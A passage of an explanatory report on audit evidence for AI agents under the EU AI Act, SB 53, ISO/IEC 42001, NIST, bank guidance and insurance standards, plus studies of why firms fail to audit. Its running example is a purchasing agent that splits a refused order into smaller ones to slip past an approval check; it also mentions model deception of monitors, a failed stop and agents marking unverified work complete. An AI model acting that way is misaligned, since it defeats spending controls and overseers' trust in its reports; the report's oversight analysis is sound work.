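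Quality is probably the hardest problem because it affects assessors' incentives. If buyers can't tell a careful assessment from a careless one, they will tend to choose the cheaper or friendlier firm, and careful firms will struggle to charge for the extra work. Assessors may then have no reason to use better access, so providing it wouldn't help.

The purchasing company can deal with some of this in its contract with the accountants. The board, not the purchasing department, should choose them and agree a fee that doesn't depend on the result. The accountants should pick their own sample, test the judge with inserted violations and send the board their first and final drafts. The contract can also define the accountants' authority, which the AI developers' agreements leave open. The head of purchasing could have thirty days to fix or dispute each finding, after which the agent loses its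 right to place orders until the board decides.

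## Fitting run evidence to laws and standards

The contract gives the accountants' findings some force, but the purchasing company could sign a weaker one next year, whereas it can't renegotiate a law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, lets the EU's AI Office enter a company's premises, copy its records and order it to keep data or explain its system. If the company refuses, the office may charge it up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. These powers mostly apply to systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities supervise most companies that only use such systems.

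An inspector, a certifier and an insurer may all want the agent's run records, but each will use them to answer different questions. Suppose the repaired approval check holds the second toner order. The record contains the request for eighty cartridges, the refused order for $12,400, the first order for forty, the held order and the version of the rule that triggered the hold. It also names the buyer who looked at the hold and the manager who approved the full amount two hours later.

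### What counts as proof

An authority or a court decides whether a company has met a legal duty. Some laws specify the evidence required, such as New York City's, which requires a bias audit of hiring tools. The EU's AI Act mostly lets the company choose its evidence, so the company risks an inspector finding that evidence inadequate. A company can reduce that risk by following a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard listed in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that the company meets the duties the standard covers. These standards are late, which is one of the EU's main reasons for postponing many of the Act's duties.

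Management-system standards concern how an organisation works, so a certifier's auditors want to see a written procedure and records showing that people follow it. They might sample the held purchase and check that the rule existed, that the named buyer responded within four hours and that the right manager approved the order. If the hold had failed, they would ask whether the company noticed and what it changed.

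Old records count for much less under standards that require product testing. The tester takes a particular version of the agent, sends it requests for eighty cartridges and counts the split orders. A record of a purchase held last spring shows that a control worked once, perhaps on a version the company has since replaced.

### Whether the AI Act covers the purchasing agent

Run evidence can help meet some of the Act's duties, but most of those duties apply only to high-risk systems, and an agent that buys toner is probably not one. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, lists the areas of use that can make a system high-risk, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. AI in regulated products such as medical devices can also be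 high-risk.

The agent could become high-risk with little change to its software. If the company also let it choose temporary workers from an agency's list, it would probably count as a recruitment system. A provider can argue that a system in one of these areas poses no significant risk, but it has to document that assessment before the system goes into use and enter the system in an EU database.

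The company's duties under the Act also depend on its role. The Act calls an organisation a provider if it develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, even for its own use, and a deployer if it uses a system under its authority. A company that builds its own hiring agent on a rented model is probably both. It then needs information from the model's supplier, and the amended Act requires the two to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will give. The company could use that agreement to get notice of model updates, so that it knows when its old test results have expired.

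Two lighter duties already apply whatever the risk. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The adopted text still places this duty on companies as well as on the Commission and member states, although the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* describes it as shifting to the latter. Chatbots and similar systems must disclose that they are AI. If the agent negotiates with a vendor's sales staff, its run record could show that they received this notice.

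### Five duties that run evidence can serve

For the rest of the Act, assume the agent also picks temporary workers and is high-risk.

Logging comes first because the other duties rely on it. Article 12 of the AI Act, reproduced with annotations on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These are events that help identify risks or substantial changes to the system, and events that people need in order to monitor it. The Act gives a minimum list of fields only for remote biometric identification. For other systems, as the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out, it doesn't specify what to record. Article 12 requires less than Koch and Wellbrock's evidence bundle. "Risk" in the article means risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, so a log could comply and still lack the request number that connects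 the two toner orders.

For human oversight, Article 14 requires the provider to build a system that people can understand, override and stop, and to help them avoid trusting it too much. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that an organisational chart doesn't prove any of this. It calls for a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority to decide, a trigger, an escalation route and a record of what happened. The held purchase supplies most of this evidence but doesn't show that the buyer was trained. If the buyer had released the order after four seconds, the record would count against the company.

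Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. They must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months is short for an audit routine, because an auditor who arrives in January might find no logs from before July.

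Providers have their own duty to monitor systems after release, under a written plan. The EU no longer plans to impose a binding template for the plan and will publish guidance with a voluntary one by September 2, 2027. Run records are the obvious source of data for this monitoring, but many belong to deployers, so providers usually need their customers' agreement to get them.

Serious incidents have deadlines. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a likely causal link, and at the latest:

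- 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident in most cases
- 10 days after if someone has died
- two days after if the incident is a widespread infringement or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

The first report can be incomplete. A $12,400 order for toner isn't a serious incident, but a hiring agent that rejected every applicant over fifty might well cause one, because the definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

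Under Article 73, the provider may not alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later study of the causes until it has informed the authorities. A team that follows the ordinary engineering instinct to repair the agent within the hour, and overwrites the faulty version, could therefore break the law. It can suspend the agent at once, but should save the model version, instructions, tools and logs before it changes anything.

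The deadlines also depend on when a company "becomes aware". An automated judge might flag the rejected applicants three weeks before a person reads the flag. The Commission's draft guidance addresses awareness, but a company with a long queue of unread flags would be in a weak position however the final version defines it.

### When the EU duties apply

The 2026 amendments moved most of these dates.

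| Duty | Article | Who owes it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | 12 | Provider | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Human oversight | 14 and 26 | Provider and deployer | The same dates |
| Monitoring by the deployer, and keeping logs | 26 | Deployer | The same dates |
| Monitoring after release | 72 | Provider | Formally August 2, 2026, but probably the same dates in practice |
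| Reporting serious incidents | 73 | Provider, alerted by the deployer | Formally August 2, 2026, but probably the same dates in practice |

Published guides disagree about the last two rows. The annotated copy of Article 73 dates incident reporting from August 2, 2026, while Latvijas Banka gives December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* also gives August 2026, but it predates the amendments.

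The amended law postpones only three sections of Chapter III, and Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, so on a literal reading they already apply. But one of the postponed sections contains the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. Until those rules apply, there are probably no high-risk systems for Articles 72 and 73 to cover, so Latvijas Banka's dates look right in practice. A company that doesn't want to rely on this reading can start reporting now, with little extra work if serious incidents are rare.

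Systems lawfully put on the market before the relevant date are also exempt from the high-risk duties until the provider significantly changes their design, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. The exemption may not last long for agents, since their models, tools and instructions change often. The version log then becomes evidence of whether an agent in use in 2028 still has the design that was on the market in 2027, and so whether it is still exempt.

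### The EU code of practice and SB 53

Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The EU's code of practice describes one way to meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models and includes commitments to assess severe risks, document the results in a model report and notify the AI Office of serious incidents.

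The code requires more follow-up on incidents than Article 73 does. Under the code, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, developers must send updates every four weeks until the incident is over, submit a final report within 60 days after that, and keep records for at least five years.

Under the amending regulation, codes of practice have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity, so signing the code doesn't establish that a developer complies. Developers may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. Such a code therefore carries more weight than a company's own policy but less than a harmonised standard.

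California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model before or when they release it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow its own framework.

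Incidents under SB 53 include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. A developer's run records therefore need to show whether each run was a test and, if so, what it was designed to provoke. Many teams leave this out of their logs because everyone on the team knows it at the time.

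Neither regime applies to the purchasing company, which doesn't develop models. Its supplier may owe these duties and might find a pattern of split orders useful, but only if the company passes it on.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, 2026, OpenAI maps its practices to these laws. The document serves as both OpenAI's safety framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework that the EU code requires. One OpenAI company is responsible for compliance in the United States, and another, in Ireland, is responsible for compliance in the EU.

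It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Severe harms include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. For each covered model, OpenAI documents why the remaining risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification, much as a safety case includes the conditions that would defeat it. OpenAI treats the result of a single capability test as a lower bound on what a model can do. At least every six months, it decides whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

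Several practices remain outside the new framework. When publishing it, OpenAI (2026) explained that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law. The older framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on legal thresholds for computing power. The new one applies to models that OpenAI has released, and to internal use only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. It has no risk tiers for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI considers easier to address by monitoring after release. The May version also contains none of the practices that came later, which are the 30-minute rule, the 35-second halt, the dissent reports and the embedded assessors. It states only that OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts.

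The gap on internal use matters most, because the Hugging Face break-in involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. OpenAI's incident plan covers a broad range of safety incidents, so the May framework makes some provision for such events. But its risk assessments before deployment don't clearly extend to an unreleased model used internally.

SB 53 penalises developers that break their own published framework, so California can probably enforce a commitment in the Frontier Governance Framework more easily than one that appears only in the Preparedness Framework. This gives a developer's lawyers a reason to keep the legal document short and to prefer "may" to "will". Mapping can therefore leave a company's best practices in its least binding document. OpenAI promises to publish material changes within 30 days with its reasons, so outsiders will be able to see whether it moves the later practices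 into the Frontier Governance Framework.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the main international standard for managing AI. Certification covers an organisation's management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and corrections, but doesn't establish that any particular model or agent is safe.

Auditors usually grant the certificate for three years and return each year to check a sample. Run evidence helps with several requirements, including event logs, monitoring in use, internal audit and the correction of faults. For the purchasing company, the best evidence might be a split order that got through. If the file shows that a reviewer found it, someone identified the cause, engineers repaired the check and a replay confirmed the repair, the auditors can see the whole system working. A firm could hold the certificate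 while its agent split an order every month, provided it kept finding and dealing with the orders. But if the same fault returned every month, a good auditor would start to doubt the corrections.

A customer who receives such a certificate should read its scope first. A company can certify the department that builds its chatbot and leave out purchasing, in which case the certificate provides no evidence about the purchasing agent.

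An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give an organisation the presumption of conformity under the EU AI Act. The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system, and its requirements overlap considerably with the standard's. But the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights, while the standard lets an organisation start from its own objectives and largely decide for itself what risk is acceptable.

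### How organisations use the NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework is voluntary, applies to any industry and has four functions. *Govern* sets responsibilities, *map* describes the system and its setting, *measure* assesses the risks, and *manage* deals with them. NIST doesn't issue certificates for the framework, so a company that calls itself "NIST-compliant" is usually reporting its own opinion.

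Most organisations use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as a checklist and a shared vocabulary, for example when a customer sends a questionnaire. Legislation can also give it legal weight. Texas's 2025 AI law gives a company a defence if it discovers a violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI. Routinely auditing runs could help a company meet both conditions. The purchasing company would file the held order under *measure*, because the check detected the split, and under *manage*, because someone could stop the purchase. The record contributes much less to *map*, where the company has to explain why it let an agent spend money at all.

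Such references do not always claim that an outsider has checked the work. OpenAI's May framework describes its approach as "informed by" ISO 42001 and the NIST framework, but claims an outside check only for information security, where it lists an ISO 27001 certification.

### US bank guidance leaves agents out

Until 2026, many banks treated the 2011 guidance on model risk from US regulators as the natural framework for overseeing AI agents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced that guidance on April 17 with *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new version covers development, validation, monitoring, governance and suppliers' products, but excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It sets no enforceable standards, and examiners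 won't criticise a bank for not complying with it. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The definition of a model also excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. If the purchasing company were a bank, the agent would be out of scope because it is agentic, the automated judge because it is generative, and the approval check because it is a fixed rule. A conventional statistical model that scored payments for fraud would be covered, even though it might do less damage than the agent.

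Banks still need to manage the risk. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* points to the next sentence of the guidance, under which a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance's scope. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece, makes a similar argument. A bank can still apply the established practices of independent validation and monitoring to its agents, and probably should, but it can't tell its board that following the April guidance covers them. The regulators said they planned to ask banks about their use of AI, including agents, so more specific guidance may follow.

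### AIUC-1 and insurance

AIUC-1 comes closer to testing the agent itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that arranges insurance for AI agents, created it as a certification standard. Its requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. An auditor reviews the company's controls, and independent testers attack the agent, for example by trying to make it leak data, invent facts, produce harmful output or misuse its tools. The certificate lasts a year, with fresh tests at least every quarter.

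Quarterly testing suits agents better than the three-year cycle of a management-system certificate, though an agent can change several times between tests. The tests also need to fit the agent's job. A general attack on tool use might never include a refused order followed by two smaller ones, so the purchasing company should ask the testers to add that case.

The link to insurance adds a financial reason to get the answer right. In the company's safety case, the possible loss was five times as large if a weak automated judge, rather than people, had read the test records. An insurer that noticed the difference would charge a higher premium for the weaker evidence, so the savings on premiums could cover the cost of better run evidence.

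However, the organisation behind the standard earns money when more companies buy insurance, which may tempt it to make certification easy. Insurers that pay the claims have the opposite incentive, but only for losses the policy covers. A supplier whom the agent ranks unfairly would have no claim on the policy, so insurers have little reason to test for unfair ranking.

### One held purchase across the regimes

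The table applies each of these regimes to the held toner order. The EU rows apply if the agent is high-risk, and the bank row applies if the company is a bank.

| Regime | Clause the record serves | What it proves | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, logging | Article 12 | The system recorded this event automatically | Logs over the system's lifetime, and a reason for the choice of events |
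| EU AI Act, human oversight | Articles 14 and 26 | A named person reviewed the order before it went out | The buyer's training, and evidence that buyers read the other holds |
| EU AI Act, deployer monitoring | Article 26 | The company was monitoring the agent and kept this log | The provider's instructions, and at least six months of other logs |
| EU AI Act, monitoring after release | Article 72 | One example of how the agent behaves in use | A monitoring plan, and data from other deployers |
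| EU AI Act, incident reporting | Article 73 | Very little, since nothing serious happened | A rehearsal of who would report, to whom and how fast |
| EU code of practice and SB 53 | None directly; both bind the model's developer | At most, that the model sometimes looks for a way round a refusal | The developer's own tests, reports and incident files |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Monitoring, event logs and control of operations | The company followed its procedure once | Internal audits, management reviews, and a scope that includes purchasing |
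| NIST framework | *Measure* and *manage* | The company can detect a split order and stop it | The work under *govern* and *map* |
| US bank guidance | None; agents are out of scope | Nothing under the guidance | The bank's own rules for agents |
| AIUC-1 | Logging and limits on tool calls | A control worked once in real use | Independent tests of the current version |

The record is useful in most rows but never sufficient on its own. The company can fill some gaps by keeping more records of the same kind, while others need a training file, a plan, an outside tester or evidence that only the supplier has.

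### Whether one body of evidence can serve them all

Vendors and researchers often promise that a company can collect its evidence once and use it everywhere. In *Traccia*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) argue for a single unalterable log that connects policies, tests and runs. Their platform, Traccia, collects traces from AI agents, adds hashes and assembles evidence packages that it maps to Articles 12, 14, 19, 26 and 50 of the AI Act.

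Evidence for one legal duty can sometimes satisfy another, and EU law already accepts this in places. A bank that complies with the EU's financial rules on internal governance automatically meets the AI Act's duty to monitor a high-risk system as a deployer. A company that has assessed a system's effects on personal data can refer to that work in its assessment of fundamental rights. Products that meet the EU's new cybersecurity law can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. But lawmakers established each of these equivalences, and a company can't create its own just by mapping one requirement to another.

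The demands on a shared log also conflict. A developer that sells an agent and follows the EU code would need to keep ordinary logs for six months and incident records for five years, while data protection law is a reason to keep less. Testers need a current version of the agent, and certifiers need a history of what people did. Evidence that the purchasing department collects about itself will satisfy a rule on logging but not a standard that requires independent tests.

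Logs can also expose passwords and access keys. In *Soei* (2026), Khan and Kumar K S, two researchers at Intel, examined 45 real sessions with coding agents and found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 records across 16 of the sessions. A company that sent such logs to an inspector, a certifier and an insurer could be giving all three its passwords. The researchers' alternative stores events and hashes but no message text. It took up about a fifth of the space and contained no such strings.

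That design protects secrets, but a log without content may have too little detail for other purposes. If the company deleted the text of the toner request and kept only its hash, an auditor could confirm that a request existed but not that it was for eighty cartridges. The best compromise is probably to store the quantity, amount, vendor and approver in separate fields and either omit the free text or keep it in a restricted archive.

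Mistakes in a shared log also affect the evidence for every regime that uses it. Khan and Kumar K S found that 58% of the tasks that agents marked as complete after editing code had no independent check between the edit and the mark. Similarly, if a buyer can tick "reviewed" in a company's log without opening the order, the tick is not reliable evidence of review under any of those regimes.

One store of run records is worth building, but each regime needs its own file that refers to the store and adds what the records lack. This still saves a good deal of work because the company documents how the request connects to the two orders only once, and the certifier, the insurer and the inspector can all use that explanation.

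### Mapping and acceptance

A mapping table shows that its maker thinks a piece of evidence fits a clause. Traccia's mapping seems reasonable for Articles 12, 19 and 26, which deal with logs. It is weaker for Article 14, because a trace can't show that the person overseeing an agent understood what it was doing. Naik and colleagues describe the aim of this kind of software as "legally binding evidence", but an authority or a court decides whether an intact file proves compliance.

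Acceptance can take several forms. A certifier may accept the evidence for one standard, within a stated scope and until a given date. An insurer may accept it by selling a policy. The Commission may assess a code of practice as adequate, or list a harmonised standard in the Official Journal. An inspector may look at the records and take no action, but this acceptance is limited because a later inspector can look again. Acceptance in one form does not automatically lead to acceptance in another.

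The purchasing company can keep track of this by adding two columns to its mapping table to show who has accepted each piece of evidence and when. It should leave them blank where the only support is a vendor's brochure or its own reading of the law. Before paying for a new log, it can send the certifier and the insurer a sample record of a held purchase and ask what else they would need. It has until December 2027 to do this for the high-risk duties, but changes will cost less if it asks before the engineers build the log.

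## Why organisations struggle to adopt audit routines

The purchasing company has kept its logs, repaired its approval check and hired accountants. Few real companies seem to do this much. Many have a written AI policy, but far fewer know whether their systems follow it.

Three explanations are common. Organisations may lack the skills, tools or access to a supplier's software that they need to audit their systems. Their audits may produce findings that nobody is responsible for or has the authority to act on. Or organisations may have little incentive to audit, since an audit costs money and can turn up something embarrassing. A company can have more than one of these problems, but each needs a different remedy. For example, better software won't help a company whose main problem is that nobody reads the findings.

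### What the 2026 surveys show

*AI in the Audit Room* (Klokner, 2026) reports that most organisations now use AI and have a policy for it, but far fewer test whether the policy works. Internal auditors often find errors in AI output after it has reached the board, a regulator or the public. O'Bannon (2026), in *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI*, puts the share that are actually ready at 27%. That figure depends heavily on what counts as "ready", and anyone who sells help with audits has a reason to define it strictly.

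Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026), in *Governing at Machine Speed*, collect further figures, mostly from surveys whose sponsors have something to sell.

| Survey | Finding | What the sponsors sell |
|---|---|---|
| IBM and the Ponemon Institute | 68% of organisations that had suffered a data breach had no AI governance policy | IBM sells AI governance software |
| Kiteworks and the Ponemon Institute | 50% could not produce a complete record of AI access within one business day | Kiteworks sells software that controls and logs the sharing of data |
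| EY and the AIUC-1 Consortium | 38% monitor AI traffic from prompt to output, and 17% monitor exchanges between agents | EY sells consulting and assurance; AIUC-1 is a certification standard |
| Cloud Security Alliance and Token Security | Organisations report 82% confidence in governing their agents but monitor 47.1% of them | Token Security sells security software for agents |
| Schellman | 42% give authority over AI governance to a single role | Schellman sells audits and certification |

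Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi describe the sample only for the IBM study, which covered 602 organisations in 16 countries. They list the EY and Token Security surveys under a single reference and cite Schellman's survey through another company's guide, so readers should check the originals before relying on these numbers.

Organisations that have suffered a breach probably have weaker controls than most, which may explain why the IBM result seems to contradict Klokner. The gap between the two Token Security figures doesn't measure overconfidence, because one measures confidence and the other counts agents.

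All these sponsors gain if readers think AI governance is poor. New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies and has no software to sell, found something similar. BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* reports that the comptroller's 2025 audit of four state agencies found no inventory of AI systems and limited training. Under state policy, agencies are now supposed to check how their AI performs, but the auditors found they had no specific procedures for testing accuracy or fairness. One agency had never tested the accuracy of the voice recognition it used to confirm people's identities, according to *New York State Needs Better Oversight* (2025).

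Loupe (2026), in *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit*, reports that 77% of internal audit functions include AI assessments in their plans. But an auditor can carry out such an assessment by reading the policy, without opening any run records. The gap between policy and testing is therefore probably wide, though any precise figure for it would be unreliable.

### Agents that ordinary staff build

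Organisations most clearly lack the means to audit AI agents when no engineer built them. Many office tools now let staff create an agent by describing what they want. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes one such agent in the legal department of a large aerospace company. When the agent began to handle sensitive work, someone asked how the department would find out if it stopped working properly and who would get the alert, but nobody could answer.

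The agent's creators knew their legal work well but had no training in keeping software reliable. The agent depends on a model, data sources, permissions and other software, all of which can change without the user touching anything. It may keep producing plausible answers from a document that went out of date months ago. Levy and Berger think users without this training tend to treat an agent like a spreadsheet, which stays the same until someone edits it.

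Suppose an office manager at the purchasing company builds an agent to reorder coffee and gives it a company card. The agent doesn't use the ordering system, so its purchases bypass the approval check. They also undermine the company's safety case, which assumes that all agents' purchases go through that system. The accountants might find the purchases on an invoice or a card statement, but there may be no run record to explain them.

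Levy and Berger propose a "readiness contract", a short list of conditions that software can check on a schedule. For the coffee agent it might read:

- The agent can reach the current price list.
- A test question about a known product returns the right price.
- The shop's ordering tool responds and returns an order number.
- The agent's report includes the vendor, quantity and amount.
- The agent has an owner who still works at the company, and someone to contact if the owner is away.

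Passing all five checks would show only that the agent still works, not that it buys sensibly, so a company whose agent spends money would want to add a spending check.

They also built a prototype auditor, a customised chatbot that reads a description of an agent and whatever evidence its owner supplies. They tested it on six scenarios. It correctly rated the agent as not ready in the four where a source was missing, an output field was missing, a tool returned an error or the agent had no valid owner. In the fifth, it reported that it couldn't determine whether a source was up to date.

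In the sixth scenario, the most relevant here, the auditor couldn't inspect the agent's private configuration, so it reported this and listed the evidence it would need. Some platforms don't let anyone export an agent's full settings, permissions or search index, and extra staff or training can't fix that. The prototype auditor runs on such a platform, so Levy and Berger published its instructions and test results but couldn't publish a complete copy of it.

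Levy and Berger wrote both the scenarios and the expected answers, so the auditor's score of six out of six shows only that the idea can work. They haven't measured how many real faults the auditor would miss, and one anecdote isn't enough to establish how common unwatched agents are. The remedy still seems sensible. The purchasing company could make staff register every agent with an owner and a purpose, and require agents that can spend money to run on platforms that can be inspected. The registration form should be short, because staff who find it tedious will probably not register their agents.

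### Missing records, tools and skills

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reviews research on why auditors struggle with AI systems. Professional developers also often leave documentation incomplete and logging inadequate. Those who work on several projects at once tend to regard documentation as time-consuming, optional and unnecessary. Without complete records, auditors can't establish how a company checked its data or who was responsible for a decision.

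When an organisation rents its model, the supplier may also deny auditors access to training data and restrict what else they can examine. Verma and colleagues add that some organisations may deliberately obscure their processes, citing trade secrets to keep outside auditors away. In those cases the access problem is one of incentives, as is the neglect of documentation that developers call "optional". Developers neglect it partly because they are short of time, but they would find the time if a release depended on it.

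Weak tools may be one reason organisations struggle to adopt audit routines. In a 2024 study cited by Verma and colleagues, Ojewale and others interviewed 35 auditors and found plenty of tools for evaluating AI systems, but these did too little to help auditors hold anyone accountable. This explanation is somewhat weaker now that companies can get free tools such as ASSERT and the Agent Control Specification. Cost remains an obstacle, particularly the cost of the computing power that large developers need for monitoring. Companies that want to hire outside expertise instead can't easily judge the quality of the assurance services on offer.

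*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) found that better tools can also create a new problem. In the study, 71 students audited a simulated shopping assistant. Most had never done such work. Each spent 12 minutes looking for failures alone and 12 minutes with AI agents that suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. With help, the average share of attempts that succeeded rose from 4.0% to 14.2%.

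The students decided what counted as a success, so the AI's flags may have influenced the number of successes they reported. When the AI offered a draft report, they submitted it without changing a word in 150 of 160 cases. The AI flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, and the students recorded the same failure category in 264 of those. Yet they counted only 51 of the 310 as successful attacks. A label that a person seems to have confirmed may therefore be one they merely left unchanged. One student admitted to not spending "much time actually thinking about it".

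### What four practitioners needed

Park and colleagues then showed the students' audit records to four professional AI evaluators in online retail. In interviews of about an hour, each evaluator tried the audit tool, looked through the records on a dashboard and explained what they would need before acting on a finding.

Four people disagreed about where to start with audit findings. One went to the category with the most failures and asked whether the model was at fault or a content filter was missing. Another would escalate privacy, fairness and policy problems however rare they were. The third wanted to know who had taken part in the audit and what the label "safety" covered. The fourth ranked findings by severity first, then by frequency. A company that sent all four the same report could get four different answers about what to fix first.

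Their requests had more in common. They wanted to know how many attempts the audit had made, because the significance of ten failures depends on whether there were twenty attempts or two thousand. They wanted to repeat a successful attack under the same conditions after a repair to see whether the repair had worked. They also wanted evidence about the auditing agents, such as when their attack methods were last updated and whether their suggestions had become repetitive. One said the job had shifted from attacking systems to managing the agents that attack them.

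Four interviews are too few to show how common any of these needs is. Even if the four people had been a random sample of practitioners and had all named the same need, the true share with that need could be as low as 47%. A random sample of four would also have about a one-in-three chance of missing a need that a quarter of practitioners have. The four came from a single industry, and several of the researchers work at eBay. The interviews are more useful as a source of ideas for an audit record than as evidence about companies in general.

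The evidence on whether people have the authority to act is thin. Park and colleagues asked what people would need to act, but didn't test whether their employers would let them. In the aerospace department, nobody knew who was responsible for fixing the agent. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi add that where one person, usually the chief information officer, has authority over AI governance, that person often can't halt a deployment. However, they cite this second-hand, alongside the Schellman survey.

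The implied remedy is to assign each finding a named owner with the power to stop the system, and to record enough detail to reproduce the failure. For a split order, the purchasing company would save the request, the refusal message, the agent's version and the vendor's prices, so that engineers could replay the run after a fix.

Nobody has compared companies with and without named owners, so there is no good estimate of how much having one helps. Naming an owner is not enough by itself. In OpenAI's failed stop of September 20, someone had acknowledged the alert, but the run continued.

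### New York City's hiring-audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 provides a much larger test of the third explanation than any interview study. The law, in force since July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers that use it must have it independently audited for race and sex bias every year, post a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates that they use it. The law was the first to require such audits of commercial hiring systems.

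The audits compare selection rates using an impact ratio. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. Under a rule of thumb from federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests a problem worth investigating. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

The law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that companies essentially decide for themselves whether they are covered. Suppose the purchasing company's agent scores temporary workers for an office in New York. If the score counts for 40% of the decision, with 30% each for an interview and references, the company needs an audit. If it keeps the same software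 and candidates but changes the weights to 30%, 35% and 35%, it doesn't need one.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The data don't show whether the 95% of employers with no posted audit broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have completed an audit and kept it private, or posted it where the students couldn't find it. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". It resembles the "cannot be decided" verdict on an order with no request number, because the public record lacks the fact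 needed to judge the case.

The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes the same caution among other employers, which may protect some applicants but doesn't produce an audit.

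The law has produced some evidence that probably wouldn't exist otherwise. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 public audits they could find up to early November 2024, but had great difficulty finding them. The city keeps no central register, so anyone who wants to compare employers has to search their websites one by one.

### Why an employer might keep a bad audit private

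The audits that employers did post look favourable. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that the Cornell students found, only nine were below 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but in a companion interview study from 2024, people who work in the audit industry said that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several said they had clients who paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit.

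Those clients are the strongest evidence for the incentive explanation. They had the means to find an auditor, pay for the work and get a result, but they held back from making it public. This evidence comes from interviews in which the auditors couldn't name their clients, but one public case fits. An employer took down an audit that had shown ratios below 0.8 in two categories. The employer may have stopped using the tool, but it didn't reply to the researchers, and they couldn't establish why it removed the audit.

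An employer's lawyer could conclude that withholding a bad audit is cheaper than posting it. The fine for not posting is up to $1,500 a day, or at most $547,500 for a year. If posting a bad audit raises the chance of a $1 million discrimination claim by five percentage points, posting costs $50,000 on average. Withholding the audit costs less than that unless the chance of the maximum fine is above about 9%. Posting a good audit carries almost no risk, so the lawyer would advise posting it. If every employer reasoned this way, the public would see mostly good audits, however biased the tools were.

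The same thing can happen inside a company. If the head of purchasing gets credit for the money the agent saves and blame for every split order, they benefit from a judge that finds few split orders. They can keep postponing the test with inserted violations without having to hide anything.

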